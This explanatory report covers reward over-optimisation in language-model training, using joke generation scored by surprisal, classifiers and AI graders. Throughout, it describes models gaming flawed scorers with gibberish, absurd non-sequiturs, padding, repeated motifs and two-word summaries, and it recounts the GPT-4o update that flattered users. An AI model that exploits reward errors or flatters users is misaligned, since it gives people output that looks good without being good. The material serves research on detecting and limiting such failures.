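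Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because it changes how often the model writes each kind of joke. With GRPO and groups of eight jokes, about 7.7% of groups contain a broken joke at the start of training and 0.8% contain an inspired one. Training therefore reinforces broken jokes about ten times as often as inspired ones, which makes broken jokes more common in the next round.

Khalaf and colleagues produced the same pattern with real model outputs. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and scored them with a reward model. They defined the true score to equal the reward model's score except in a top slice of responses, where the true score fell as the reward model's score rose. As n grew, the true score of the response best-of-n picked rose and then fell. When the mismatch affected only the top 5% of responses, a rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring response gave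 a true score about 10% higher than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

They also offer a proof that, as n grows, average true quality either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. If one joke in ten million were brilliant and scored 8, the chance of a good joke would rise to 3.5%, drop sharply, and rise again once n reached the millions. The result does hold when quality first rises with the score and then falls, as in the soup example. In that case, someone who can pay people to judge a sample of outputs can look for a single best value of n.

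### The 2022 measurements

The standard measurements of over-optimisation come from the experiment by Gao and colleagues outlined in the first section. The gold reward model that stood in for people had 6 billion parameters. It scored pairs of answers to everyday instructions, and the higher-scoring answer always counted as the better one. The smaller reward models had 3 million to 3 billion parameters and learned from up to 90,000 of these comparisons. The generator had 1.2 billion parameters.

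Gao and colleagues plotted the results against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original. If R is the gain in gold score, the curves that fitted were

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

Here α describes how much the gold score gains from optimisation, and β how quickly that gain erodes. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats of KL divergence, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 samples. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, so it declines more gently. Its formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where the slope is infinite, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

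Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well.

Larger scorers helped. Both coefficients for best-of-n changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the scorer's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every size, and only β shrank as the scorer grew. More training data also helped, but only past about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, scorers of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons brought an improvement, but going over the same comparisons four times did not.

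A larger generator made little difference to over-optimisation. One with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller generator's.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Optimisation moves the text away from anything the small scorers saw in training, and their scores for such text are unreliable. If this explanation is right, the improvement in β with size means that larger scorers are more reliable on unfamiliar text.

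The curves are averages, and individual cases are much less regular. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of the generator's 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and it scored far higher with the small reward model but −0.34 with the gold one. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. A sponge is the right answer, so the gold model should have scored it above the pothole answer. Gao and colleagues measured how far the small models' scores differed from the gold model's, and the difference between the gold model and human judgement is an additional error.

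### What later work confirms and revises

Later theory supports the rise and fall. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n over-optimises at large n if the reward model has a fixed amount of error. Lambert recounts a well-known case outside the laboratory. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model validated nearly anything users told it, including one user's feeling of being a god. OpenAI's usual measurements had looked good, but it withdrew the update three days later. Lambert attributes the model's behaviour to training that pushed hardest on whichever reward was easiest to raise.

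The largest revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean law for how results improve with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min{ ln M, K } )

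The best of N random draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by about √(2 ln N) standard deviations. Allowing K nats of KL divergence is like allowing a choice among e^K texts, but M comparisons involve at most 2M different texts, and the scorer has learned nothing about the quality of the rest. The smaller of e^K and 2M therefore determines the gain. This argument implies that the KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 extra nats. Optimising further risks selecting for the scorer's errors.

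To test this, Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with newer and larger models. The gold standard was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the scorers had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each scorer they found the n, up to 8,192, at which the gold score peaked. With the smallest scorers and noiseless labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, against 57.1% for M itself. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, too close to decide between the two, although the results for larger scorers fit the square root better. Under either formula, the ceiling rises slowly with more data. By the square-root formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

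Like Gao and colleagues in 2022, Aouad and colleagues used a model as the judge instead of a person. They only selected or reweighted finished responses, whereas Gao and colleagues also trained generators. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences and with trained generators as future work.

A word's probability carries some information about originality, since a joke that everyone tells is likely to be a probable one. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that a scorer learns only from comparisons. Nobody trains surprisal on comparisons of originality, so the formula allows no gain from using it. But the information in surprisal is fixed when the language model is trained, so the user can't move the peak further out by collecting more ratings, as they could with a reward model.

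### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

The KL penalty is meant to stop a generator from going far wrong by keeping it close to the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, with rare results far larger than all the others, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

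The proof works by making extreme texts slightly less rare. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³, a heavy tail. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion texts. If training raises this to once in a hundred, the average score goes up by at least 10. These texts add to the KL divergence their new frequency multiplied by the logarithm of how many times more common they have become, and the logarithm keeps this amount small. The table compares this with an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above x is e^(−x).

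| Scores made commoner | New frequency | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for the same improvement in average score shrinks towards zero as the texts get more extreme. A generator can therefore reach any average score with almost no KL divergence. Its other 99,999 texts are the same as before, so the wanted property stays at the level of the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. With a light tail, the KL divergence needed doesn't shrink, so a generator can't raise its average score this way.

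The theorem shows only that such generators exist. Kwa and colleagues expect that whether training finds them will depend on how the training goes. Reassuringly, they also prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises the wanted property without limit if that property has no upper limit and if it and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other.

The tails of the error distribution also matter when there is no KL penalty. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens when someone keeps only the highest-scoring fraction of options. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, which is much higher than is likely for any anomaly score. If the errors are normal, their rough rule lets one select as strictly as one in 50 billion before the score stops being informative among the remaining options. If the errors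 have heavy enough tails, keeping less than the top 14% can be counter-productive, and that is only about as strict as taking the best of seven. Because the correlation is the same in both cases, measuring it on ordinary text gives very little indication of how strictly one can safely select.

### What is known about the tails of real scorers

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked approximately normal in most of these tests, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

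Random sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also used a search method designed to find inputs that a model scores highly. The best input it found for Starling scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. That input was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require over 13 nats and add only about 0.02 to the average score. This is good evidence that these two models are light-tailed in practice, although no search can cover every possible text. They tested only the scores directly, and inferred from them that the errors are probably light-tailed too.

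Light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't make quality fall, but it did fall in the 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors aren't independent of quality. In their example, only mediocre texts have any error. Those errors are normally distributed and average zero, yet mediocre texts make up a growing share of the texts selected, and eventually nearly all of them, as one selects harder on the score. An excellent text can reach a very high score on merit, but mediocre texts with large errors do so far more often.

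Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, confirm that the dependence between goal and error can matter as much as the tails. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps improving under selection even if they are correlated. But the paper also constructs a heavy-tailed case in which low-quality options tend to have the largest errors. In that case, selection drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter, which is the opposite of what the results for independent errors would suggest.

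None of these tests covered anomaly scores, but we can answer part of the question from the formulas. Suppose the score is surprisal under the reference model itself. Every token with a surprisal above t has a probability below e^(−t), so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance of drawing one with a surprisal above 20 nats is at most about one in ten thousand, and above 30 nats at most about one in 200 million. This exponential tail only just counts as light. A KL penalty therefore does restrain training on surprisal, and a later section gives the exact result of combining the two.

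The guarantee disappears if the scorer and the generator are unrelated models, because the generator may quite often write text to which the scorer assigns almost zero probability. Summing surprisal instead of averaging it adds a further risk from very long texts. Classifier log-odds and likelihood ratios have no general upper bound either. Anyone planning to optimise one of these scores could repeat the checks of Kwa and colleagues, which took only about 13 hours on a single graphics processor.

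Oddballness can't exceed 1, embedding distance can't exceed 2 and a grader's marks can't exceed the top of the scale, so the heavy-tail theorem doesn't apply to them. But scores with a maximum can still be over-optimised in the ordinary way. No soup joke in the inspired-or-broken example scores more than 6, yet best-of-n ends up returning almost only broken ones, because all the scorer's errors are on the worst texts.

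## What the text turns into

The jokes that score highest on surprisal are bad in a different way from the jokes that a language model grades highest. Text can score highly on any scorer without being original, and optimisation tends to find the easiest way to do so. The table uses invented examples to show what may happen to a soup joke under each scorer.

| What the text becomes | Scores that invite it | Invented specimen |
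|---|---|---|
| Noise and rare tokens | Surprisal, oddballness | "Soup vexil 7Q the of;; ladleward calx." |
| A switch of subject, language or format | Embedding distance, likelihood ratios, classifiers | "Waiter, there's a fly in my soup. Surface water shall discharge to the public sewer (s. 4)." |
| Unrelated images strung together | A language model grading originality | "My soup divorced the moon, so a lighthouse sued my grandfather's croutons." |
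| Repetition and stock motifs | Trained classifiers and graders | "The soup was a tiny wizard. The bill was a tiny wizard. I tipped the tiny wizard." |
| Filler and remarks about the task | Graders, summed surprisal | "This joke boldly reinvents the classic soup format. Bonus joke: the spoon agrees!" |

The outcome also depends on the generator, because best-of-n and GRPO can only favour text that the generator already writes sometimes. A current chat model at normal settings rarely writes noise, but it can easily put three irrelevant animals into a joke. If a scorer overrates both, fluent text with irrelevant details will probably appear before noise does.

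### Noise and rare tokens

A few noise tokens can be enough to raise a text's mean surprisal. If a joke has 20 tokens with a surprisal of 1 nat each, replacing two of them with junk tokens of 12 nats each raises the mean from 1 to 2.1 nats. A readable joke with a couple of stray fragments can therefore score twice as high as the clean version, and someone skimming the results might mistake the fragments for a formatting error.

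Training that has nothing to do with surprise can also reinforce gibberish. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and developers often reward them only for the final answer. GRPO applies an output's advantage to every token in it. If two of 16 attempts at a maths problem are right, every token in those two gets an advantage of about +2.6, including any nonsense in the middle of the working.

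When nonsense is equally common in right and wrong attempts, training's pushes toward and away from it cancel out on average. But a rare string appears in few attempts, so training may reinforce its first appearances by chance, and each reinforcement makes the string more common.

Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, guarded against a closely related problem when they trained a small model for maths and code. Their answer-checking program would accept a correct final answer even after a long stretch of repeated text. They gave repetitive outputs no reward, whether or not the answer was correct, and separately tracked rare tokens as a sign of gibberish. If the reward is surprisal itself, gibberish hardly depends on luck to be rewarded, because junk tokens directly increase the reward.

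### Switches of subject, language or format

Changing the subject is the quickest way to raise embedding distance, but changing the language may also work, depending on the embedding model. A model trained on many languages may place a German translation of a joke close to the English original, so that translating it gains little. A model trained only on English could place any German sentence far from every joke. Likelihood ratios also reward a change of subject, as in the earlier example of parliamentary proceedings.

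A generator can also move outside the scorer's training data by changing the length of its output, as some older experiments with learned quality scores show. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise groups of news articles. The reward came from a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to every article in the group, and it was right 79% of the time on held-out examples. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data was seven tokens long. After reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the model's summaries had at most two tokens. The classifier's verdicts were defensible, since a two-word summary can hardly misrepresent an article, but the summaries were useless.

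Pang and colleagues also set up a controlled version with Sudoku grids, where a program can check whether the answer is right. The generator completed a grid from its first part, and a classifier scored the result for validity. In one version, the classifier had learned only from grids ending in 1. This classifier wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1 and 659 in 1,000 invalid grids ending in another number. The generator's average reward rose above 0.8, which should mean that about 80% of its grids were valid, but fewer than 10% were.

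The classifier had scored 96.5% on its own test set. That set contained only grids ending in 1, so it couldn't have revealed the problem.

### Unrelated images strung together

A joke that combines soup, the moon and a lawsuit is not one of the 25 that ChatGPT used to tell, so a grader has some reason to rate it highly for originality. Judging whether the combination makes sense is much harder.

In an amateur experiment posted online in 2025, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote jokes, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded them, and the experimenter trained Qwen on the grades with GRPO. At first GPT-4.1 rated only how funny each joke was, from 1 to 5, and Qwen kept repeating classic jokes. The experimenter then wrote a more detailed rubric with separate points for originality.

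Scores rose, and Qwen was soon writing absurdities. It also began adding "bonus jokes" after the main one. GPT-4.1 gave one such joke 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality, and the experimenter thought the added "tiny alien spaceship" had helped. The best joke of the run scored 20 on the full rubric, but the experimenter found it much less funny than GPT-4.1's score implied.

Originality seemed to have too much weight, so the experimenter wrote a second prompt that had GPT-4.1 give only a humour score, taking originality into account. Scores rose again, though never above 9 out of 10. One of the joint top scorers was a joke about a timeshare in hell. GPT-4.1 scored jokes about people swindled by the devil so highly that the experimenter became suspicious and resumed training from an earlier version of Qwen.

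A few hours later, this produced what was supposed to be the funniest joke of all time. It starts with a cat and a laser pointer, then the cat speaks and gets fired, followed by wizardry, portals to a "Realm of Snacks", mice forming a union and an accidental LinkedIn message. No prompt had asked for absurd or "oddly profound" jokes. The experimenter concluded that Qwen had learned "the sort of garbage that GPT-4.1 likes".

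The jokes were still absurd after the prompt changed, so the separate originality points can't have been the whole cause. Some readers of the experiment suspected the grader and tried others. One of them had Claude 3.7 grade the cat joke. It gave the joke 6 out of 10 but explained the humour poorly when asked. The same reader then told Claude to expect many jokes, some good and some bad, and to be completely honest about each. This time it gave the joke 3 out of 10 and accurately criticised it as disjointed. Adding examples of graded jokes to the prompt also seemed to help.

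The grader and its instructions were therefore partly at fault, but changing them does not reliably fix the problem. Another reader got the same criticism from Claude, but still with a mark of 7. Someone who tried a range of prompts on OpenAI's models could not reliably get marks below 7 or 8 for the jokes, even after adding to the prompt that non-sequiturs aren't funny. These trials were all informal, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model.

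A model can write a joke that graders overrate without being trained to do so. One reader asked o4-mini for a joke with all its humour in the last line. It wrote about a narrator who spends weeks on the genetics of wheat and yeast, then realises they were looking for their family history in a sourdough starter. The reader could make no sense of it, but GPT-4o and Claude both rated it funnier than the most popular joke on a Reddit forum for clean jokes, and Gemini rated it only slightly lower. Graders from different companies can evidently share a weakness, so averaging their scores may not remove it.

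Literary prose has the same problem. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (The Star, 2026) reports on tests by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He started with a plain text about a man walking down a street in the rain and wrote increasingly far-fetched versions of it. *ChatGPT gives high rank to meaningless sentences sparking academic concern* (The News) says he asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate sentences out of 10 for literary quality. The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on.

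Heilig tested the graders directly, without training anything against them, so the bias was there before any optimiser could exploit it. A generator trained on such marks would be rewarded for writing pseudo-literary nonsense. Other research on short stories found that ratings from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed significantly from people's and that both models favoured their own stories. If a generator and its grader come from the same family, the grader may well overrate the kind of text the generator already tends to write.

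An obvious response is to score relevance as well as surprise, as a project on cartoon captions did.

### Repetition and stock motifs

Most graders score each text separately, so if a grader overrates jokes about wizards, the hundredth wizard joke scores as well as the first. A generator optimised against an originality grader can therefore end up repeating the same joke.

A few mislabelled examples can give a scorer such a preference. In another Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. They deliberately mislabelled 500 invalid grids as valid, and these were the only grids in the set that ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out grids, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that they tested.

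The generator exploited this soon after training began. About 85% of its grids ended in 7 and its average reward passed 0.8, while the share of valid grids stayed below 15%. When a generator instead learned to imitate the grids labelled valid, errors included, 74.7% of its grids were valid. Errors in 0.05% of the labels did little harm to imitation but were enough to make reinforcement learning fail.

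Such patterns also occur in real data without being planted. Pang and colleagues trained a scorer on Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked the errors. The experts had left 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") unmarked, which is unsurprising because an ellipsis is hard to get wrong. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 23.1 before this training to at most 21.0 with it.

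The pattern changed when Pang and colleagues repeated the experiment. In one run, the generator favoured the word "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the experts' data but was marked correct about 95% of the time. One translation said that 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of the Zika virus. In another run, the generator kept using "in accordance with". The researchers suspect that if someone banned these words, the generator would find others, perhaps less conspicuous ones.

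A learned score can fail to penalise outright repetition in the same way. BLEURT is a translation score trained on human ratings. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in its training data had repeats making up over 40% of their three-token sequences, so it had almost no examples from which to learn to penalise such repetition. Pang and colleagues used BLEURT to train a German-to-English translator. Among its translations of the longest source texts, those with that much repetition averaged 42.7 on BLEURT, and those with less than half as much averaged 42.3. Repetition and the score both increased during training.

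Surprisal would at least have penalised the repetition, but not "conduct", which is quite a surprising word in a sentence about a virus.

These experiments used small, specialised models, and Pang and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, without measuring how often they do. A similar failure has since occurred in a very widely used product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The cause was a reward for playful style rather than an anomaly score, but the case shows how a vague stylistic reward can lead a model to repeat one motif.

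OpenAI first looked into ChatGPT's mentions of goblins and gremlins after launching GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem very alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became more common still and were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

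The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language and asked the model to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which partly explains why it mentioned goblins. To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

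Developers had applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions of creatures rose there, they also rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit carried over and that later training made it worse. Some outputs from reinforcement learning became examples for later training, so the next round started with mentions of goblins already in the data. A search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

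OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had that personality. For Codex, its coding assistant, OpenAI had to rely on an instruction to reduce mentions of goblins.

### Filler and remarks to the grader

Some text raises the score without being part of the joke. When the score is summed surprisal, any extra sentence raises it. Graders can also give higher scores for additions, as with Qwen's bonus jokes.

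Another amateur project trained Kimi K2, a very large open model, to write comedy. A smaller model graded each joke on seven criteria, such as whether it named specific people and whether it stuck to one premise. After a few hundred training steps, Kimi was ending every sentence with laughing emojis, because jokes with them scored higher. The developer added an eighth criterion that gave an automatic zero for signals of laughter and for commentary on the joke.

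The same developer had earlier asked GPT-4o-mini for funny and unfunny versions of existing material, hoping to train on the contrast. The "funny" versions were long, manic and full of references, so training on those pairs would have taught the generator to pad its text. The "unfunny" versions were often closer to real deadpan humour.

One variant of the GPT-4.1 experiment rewarded the least funny joke instead of the funniest. In Qwen's top entry, a dog said it was "not a dog person", and a note after the joke explained that literally nobody would laugh. The experimenter found this funnier than the jokes in the original experiment.

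Microsoft's phi-4-reasoning, used as the generator, produced a joke that asked why a coffee bean had failed at prom and answered with a long string of repeated symbols. The explanation that followed described the joke as predictable and attributed this to its stale punchline, "To get to the other side", which the joke did not contain. The grader, o4-mini, gave the output 10 out of 10 for unfunniness.

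That mark is hard to dispute, since a string of symbols is not funny, but someone who asks for an unfunny joke presumably still wants a joke. It is also unclear whether o4-mini gave the mark for the symbols alone or because it accepted the explanation. Grading the text again without the explanation would help to settle this. Either way, a learned grader can evidently reward noise, as surprisal does, when the prompt leaves room for it.

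### Why fluent failures are harder to notice

Readers and fairly simple software can both spot gibberish at once, because it has unusual tokens and very high surprisal under almost any language model. The cat joke has neither. Its sentences are grammatical and each makes sense alone, so it would probably pass a check on spelling or average surprisal. The problem is how the sentences relate to each other, and judging that takes about as much understanding as judging the joke.

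Readers also tend to assume that fluent text makes sense. The reader who was given the sourdough joke began by trying to work out whether it was a pun on "pedigree" and "lineage". Readers of a poem or an experimental story can even more easily assume that they have missed the point. Requests for originality strengthen this assumption, because good original work is sometimes puzzling at first.

A stock motif may do no harm in any single text. OpenAI describes one "little goblin" in an answer as harmless or even charming, and says that the habit crept in without the failed evaluation or sudden jump in a training metric that usually reveals a fault. Readers can notice the repetition only by comparing many outputs. Suppose one joke in 20 is gibberish. Someone who reads ten jokes has a 40% chance of seeing at least one that is gibberish, and one is enough to show that something is wrong. If instead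 one joke in 20 contains a wizard, the reader must see at least two wizards before suspecting anything. The chance of that is only 9% with ten jokes, but 96% with 100.

The training curves don't help detect this either. In the GPT-4.1 experiment they looked healthy under both prompts, and the experimenter found the problem by reading the jokes.

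## What penalties, filters and early stopping can hold back

The usual protection against these failures is the KL penalty, and we can derive exactly where training with it leads. When the reward is surprisal under the reference model, the penalty and the reward partly cancel, and training leads to the reference model at a different temperature.

### Where training on surprisal leads

Let p(y) be the probability that the reference model gives a text y, π(y) the probability after training, r(y) the reward and b the weight of the KL penalty. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise

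Σ π(y) r(y) − b Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / p(y)]

subject to the probabilities π(y) adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, an extra number that enforces the condition. At the best π, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

r(y) − b × (ln[π(y) / p(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging, ln π(y) equals ln p(y) + r(y)/b plus a constant that is the same for every text. Therefore

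π(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/b)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and control theory, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Now let the reward be w times surprisal under the reference model, so r(y) = −w ln p(y). Then exp(r(y)/b) is p(y)^(−w/b), and the best generator is

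π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 − w/b)

Raising probabilities to a power and rescaling them is the same as setting a temperature. Here the temperature is 1/(1 − w/b), and it applies to whole texts. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) prove more generally that adding a multiple of the reference model's log-probability to any other reward only changes the reference model's temperature.

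The table applies the formula to a reference model that can write only three texts.

| w/b | Old joke | Fresher joke | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.70 |

At w/b = 0.5, the fresher joke is about 2.5 times as common as before, but the junk is about seven times as common. At w/b = 1, every text is equally likely. This is much worse with a full vocabulary than with three texts, because 50,000 tokens allow about 10⁹⁴ different texts of 20 tokens, and nearly all of them are noise. Above 1, the text that was least probable becomes the most common.

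So b has to be larger than w, probably much larger, because there are so many junk tokens. Suppose that at every position, 100 sensible tokens share 99.9% of the probability and 49,900 junk tokens share the other 0.1%. At w/b = 0.25, the junk tokens' share rises to 2.6%, and the chance that a 20-token joke contains at least one junk token rises from 2% to 41%. At w/b = 0.5, about two tokens in five are junk.

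A temperature over whole texts also favours texts that come in many interchangeable versions. Suppose the reference model adds a random ten-digit telephone number to one joke in a million. Each numbered version is then 10¹⁶ times less probable than the plain joke. At w/b = 0.5, each is only 10⁸ times less probable, but there are 10¹⁰ possible numbers, so the best generator writes the joke with a telephone number 100 times as often as without one.

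### Temperature over whole texts in practice

The usual temperature setting works on one token at a time, and its results can differ from those of a temperature over whole texts. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, compared the two. They start by splitting the KL divergence into two parts:

KL = average surprisal under the reference model − average surprisal under the generator itself

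The second part is the generator's entropy, which measures how varied its output is. Rewarding surprisal under the reference model cancels some or all of the first part and leaves the second unchanged. Slocum and colleagues get the same effect by giving the two parts separate weights.

Ordinary preference training can exaggerate majority preferences. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, a fairly typical penalty weight of 0.1 makes the generator give the popular answer 99.9999% of the time. This may partly explain why chatbots tell the same few jokes.

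Slocum and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on human preferences and had it write two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. After ordinary tuning, the doctor often had the same name. A per-token temperature of 1.4 gave more variety but also many non-words, and one sample story broke down into fragments of computer code. A whole-text temperature of 2 increased variety about as much with much less damage, although quality began to fall at higher temperatures.

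This is encouraging, but it doesn't carry over directly to training with a surprise reward. Slocum and colleagues trained on pairs of existing answers that people had compared, so training was unlikely to lead their model to junk or telephone numbers, and the preferences helped it distinguish good text from bad. With surprisal as the only reward, only the reference model makes that distinction, and the reward weakens its influence. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives the best generator when that influence is gone, which corresponds to w = b here. Its probability of producing y is proportional to exp(r(y)/b), where r is whatever other reward remains, so r alone has to keep out the noise.

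The formulas describe the best possible generator, which real training may not produce. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, tried two ways of reaching the same distribution, p(y) exp(r(y)/b). They worked mainly with image generators that turn random noise into a picture in one or a few steps. Retraining the generator to make four-step pictures raised the reward but substantially reduced variety and fidelity to the prompt. The reward also rose, with less damage, when they froze the generator and trained only a second model that supplies its noise. They suspect that changing the weights of such a generator destroys some of what it had learned. Ordinary language models have no comparable noise input to train, but best-of-n also leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

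### What averaging over length changes

With mean surprisal as the reward, the exponent depends on the number of tokens T:

π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 − w/(bT))

The same setting therefore affects short texts much more than long ones. At w/b = 10, a 200-token story has an exponent of 0.95 and barely changes, while a 20-token joke has an exponent of 0.5. At ten tokens the exponent is zero, so all texts of that length are equally likely. At five tokens it is −1, and the least probable texts become the most common.

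If the generator may write texts of any length, it can avoid the penalty by writing very short ones. A one-token text with a surprisal of 15 nats loses at most 15 nats of log-probability and gains the equivalent of 150 nats from the reward at this setting. It outweighs all possible 20-token texts combined. The two-word summaries in Pang and colleagues' experiments came from a different reward, but a generator trained on mean surprisal could well become just as terse. Setting a minimum length well above w/b tokens, or comparing only texts of equal length, prevents this.

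### When another model does the scoring

If the surprisal comes from a separate model q, the reward no longer cancels against the penalty. The best generator is

π(y) ∝ p(y) × q(y)^(−w/b)

This favours text that the reference model rates as normal and the scorer rates as odd. Some of that text may be fresh, but the two ratings differ most on text unlike the scorer's training data. Suppose the reference model was trained on many languages and the scorer mostly on English. The figures below are invented, with w/b = 0.5.

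| Text | Reference model, p | Scorer, q | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old joke | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Fresher joke | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Old joke in Welsh | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.89 |

If the reference model had also been the scorer, the Welsh version would have reached a share of only 7%. With a separate scorer, keeping w/b below 1 does not safely limit that share, because q can be arbitrarily small. A separate scorer can therefore produce the heavy-tailed errors that defeat a KL penalty.

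Capping the score would help. With a cap of 4.6 nats of surprisal, the Welsh joke would fall back to 7%. But choosing the cap requires knowing roughly how much surprisal a good joke can have under that scorer.

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) ran into the same problem with single tokens. The method tries to improve a large language model's text by steering it away from the faults of a small one. It scores each token by its log-probability under the large model minus its log-probability under the small model. In one example, the correct next token was "1961", but "NetMessage" got the highest score, 10.6. Both models gave "NetMessage" a tiny probability, but its score was high because the small model's probability (8 × 10⁻¹⁴) was far lower than the large model's (3 × 10⁻⁹).

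Subtracting one log-probability from the other with equal weight corresponds to w/b = 1 in the formula. At w/b = 0.5, "NetMessage" would get a weight of about 0.01, while "1961", with a probability of 0.1 under the large model, would get at least 0.1, however probable it was under the small one. Putting less weight on the scorer would therefore have kept "NetMessage" below "1961", but a real vocabulary contains many other tokens like "NetMessage".

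### Quality floors

The 2022 method excludes "NetMessage" by setting a probability floor. It applies the contrast only to tokens whose probability under the large model is at least a tenth of the most probable token's. With this floor, people comparing texts for coherence preferred the method's output 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) questions how much of such an improvement comes from the contrast. It studies models that handle images as well as text, and includes a version that keeps the floor but drops the contrast. It calls the gains credited to contrastive decoding spurious. Anyone who combines a floor with a surprise score should run the same control, because the floor alone may explain any improvement.

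A floor on probability can also exclude good surprises, as nucleus sampling did with "political" after "The soup was too". The probability of "hot" is 0.50 and that of "political" is 0.04, so a floor at one tenth of the probability of "hot", or 0.05, would also exclude "political". A floor at one twentieth, or 0.025, would keep "political" and still exclude the junk, but the right fraction will differ from joke to joke.

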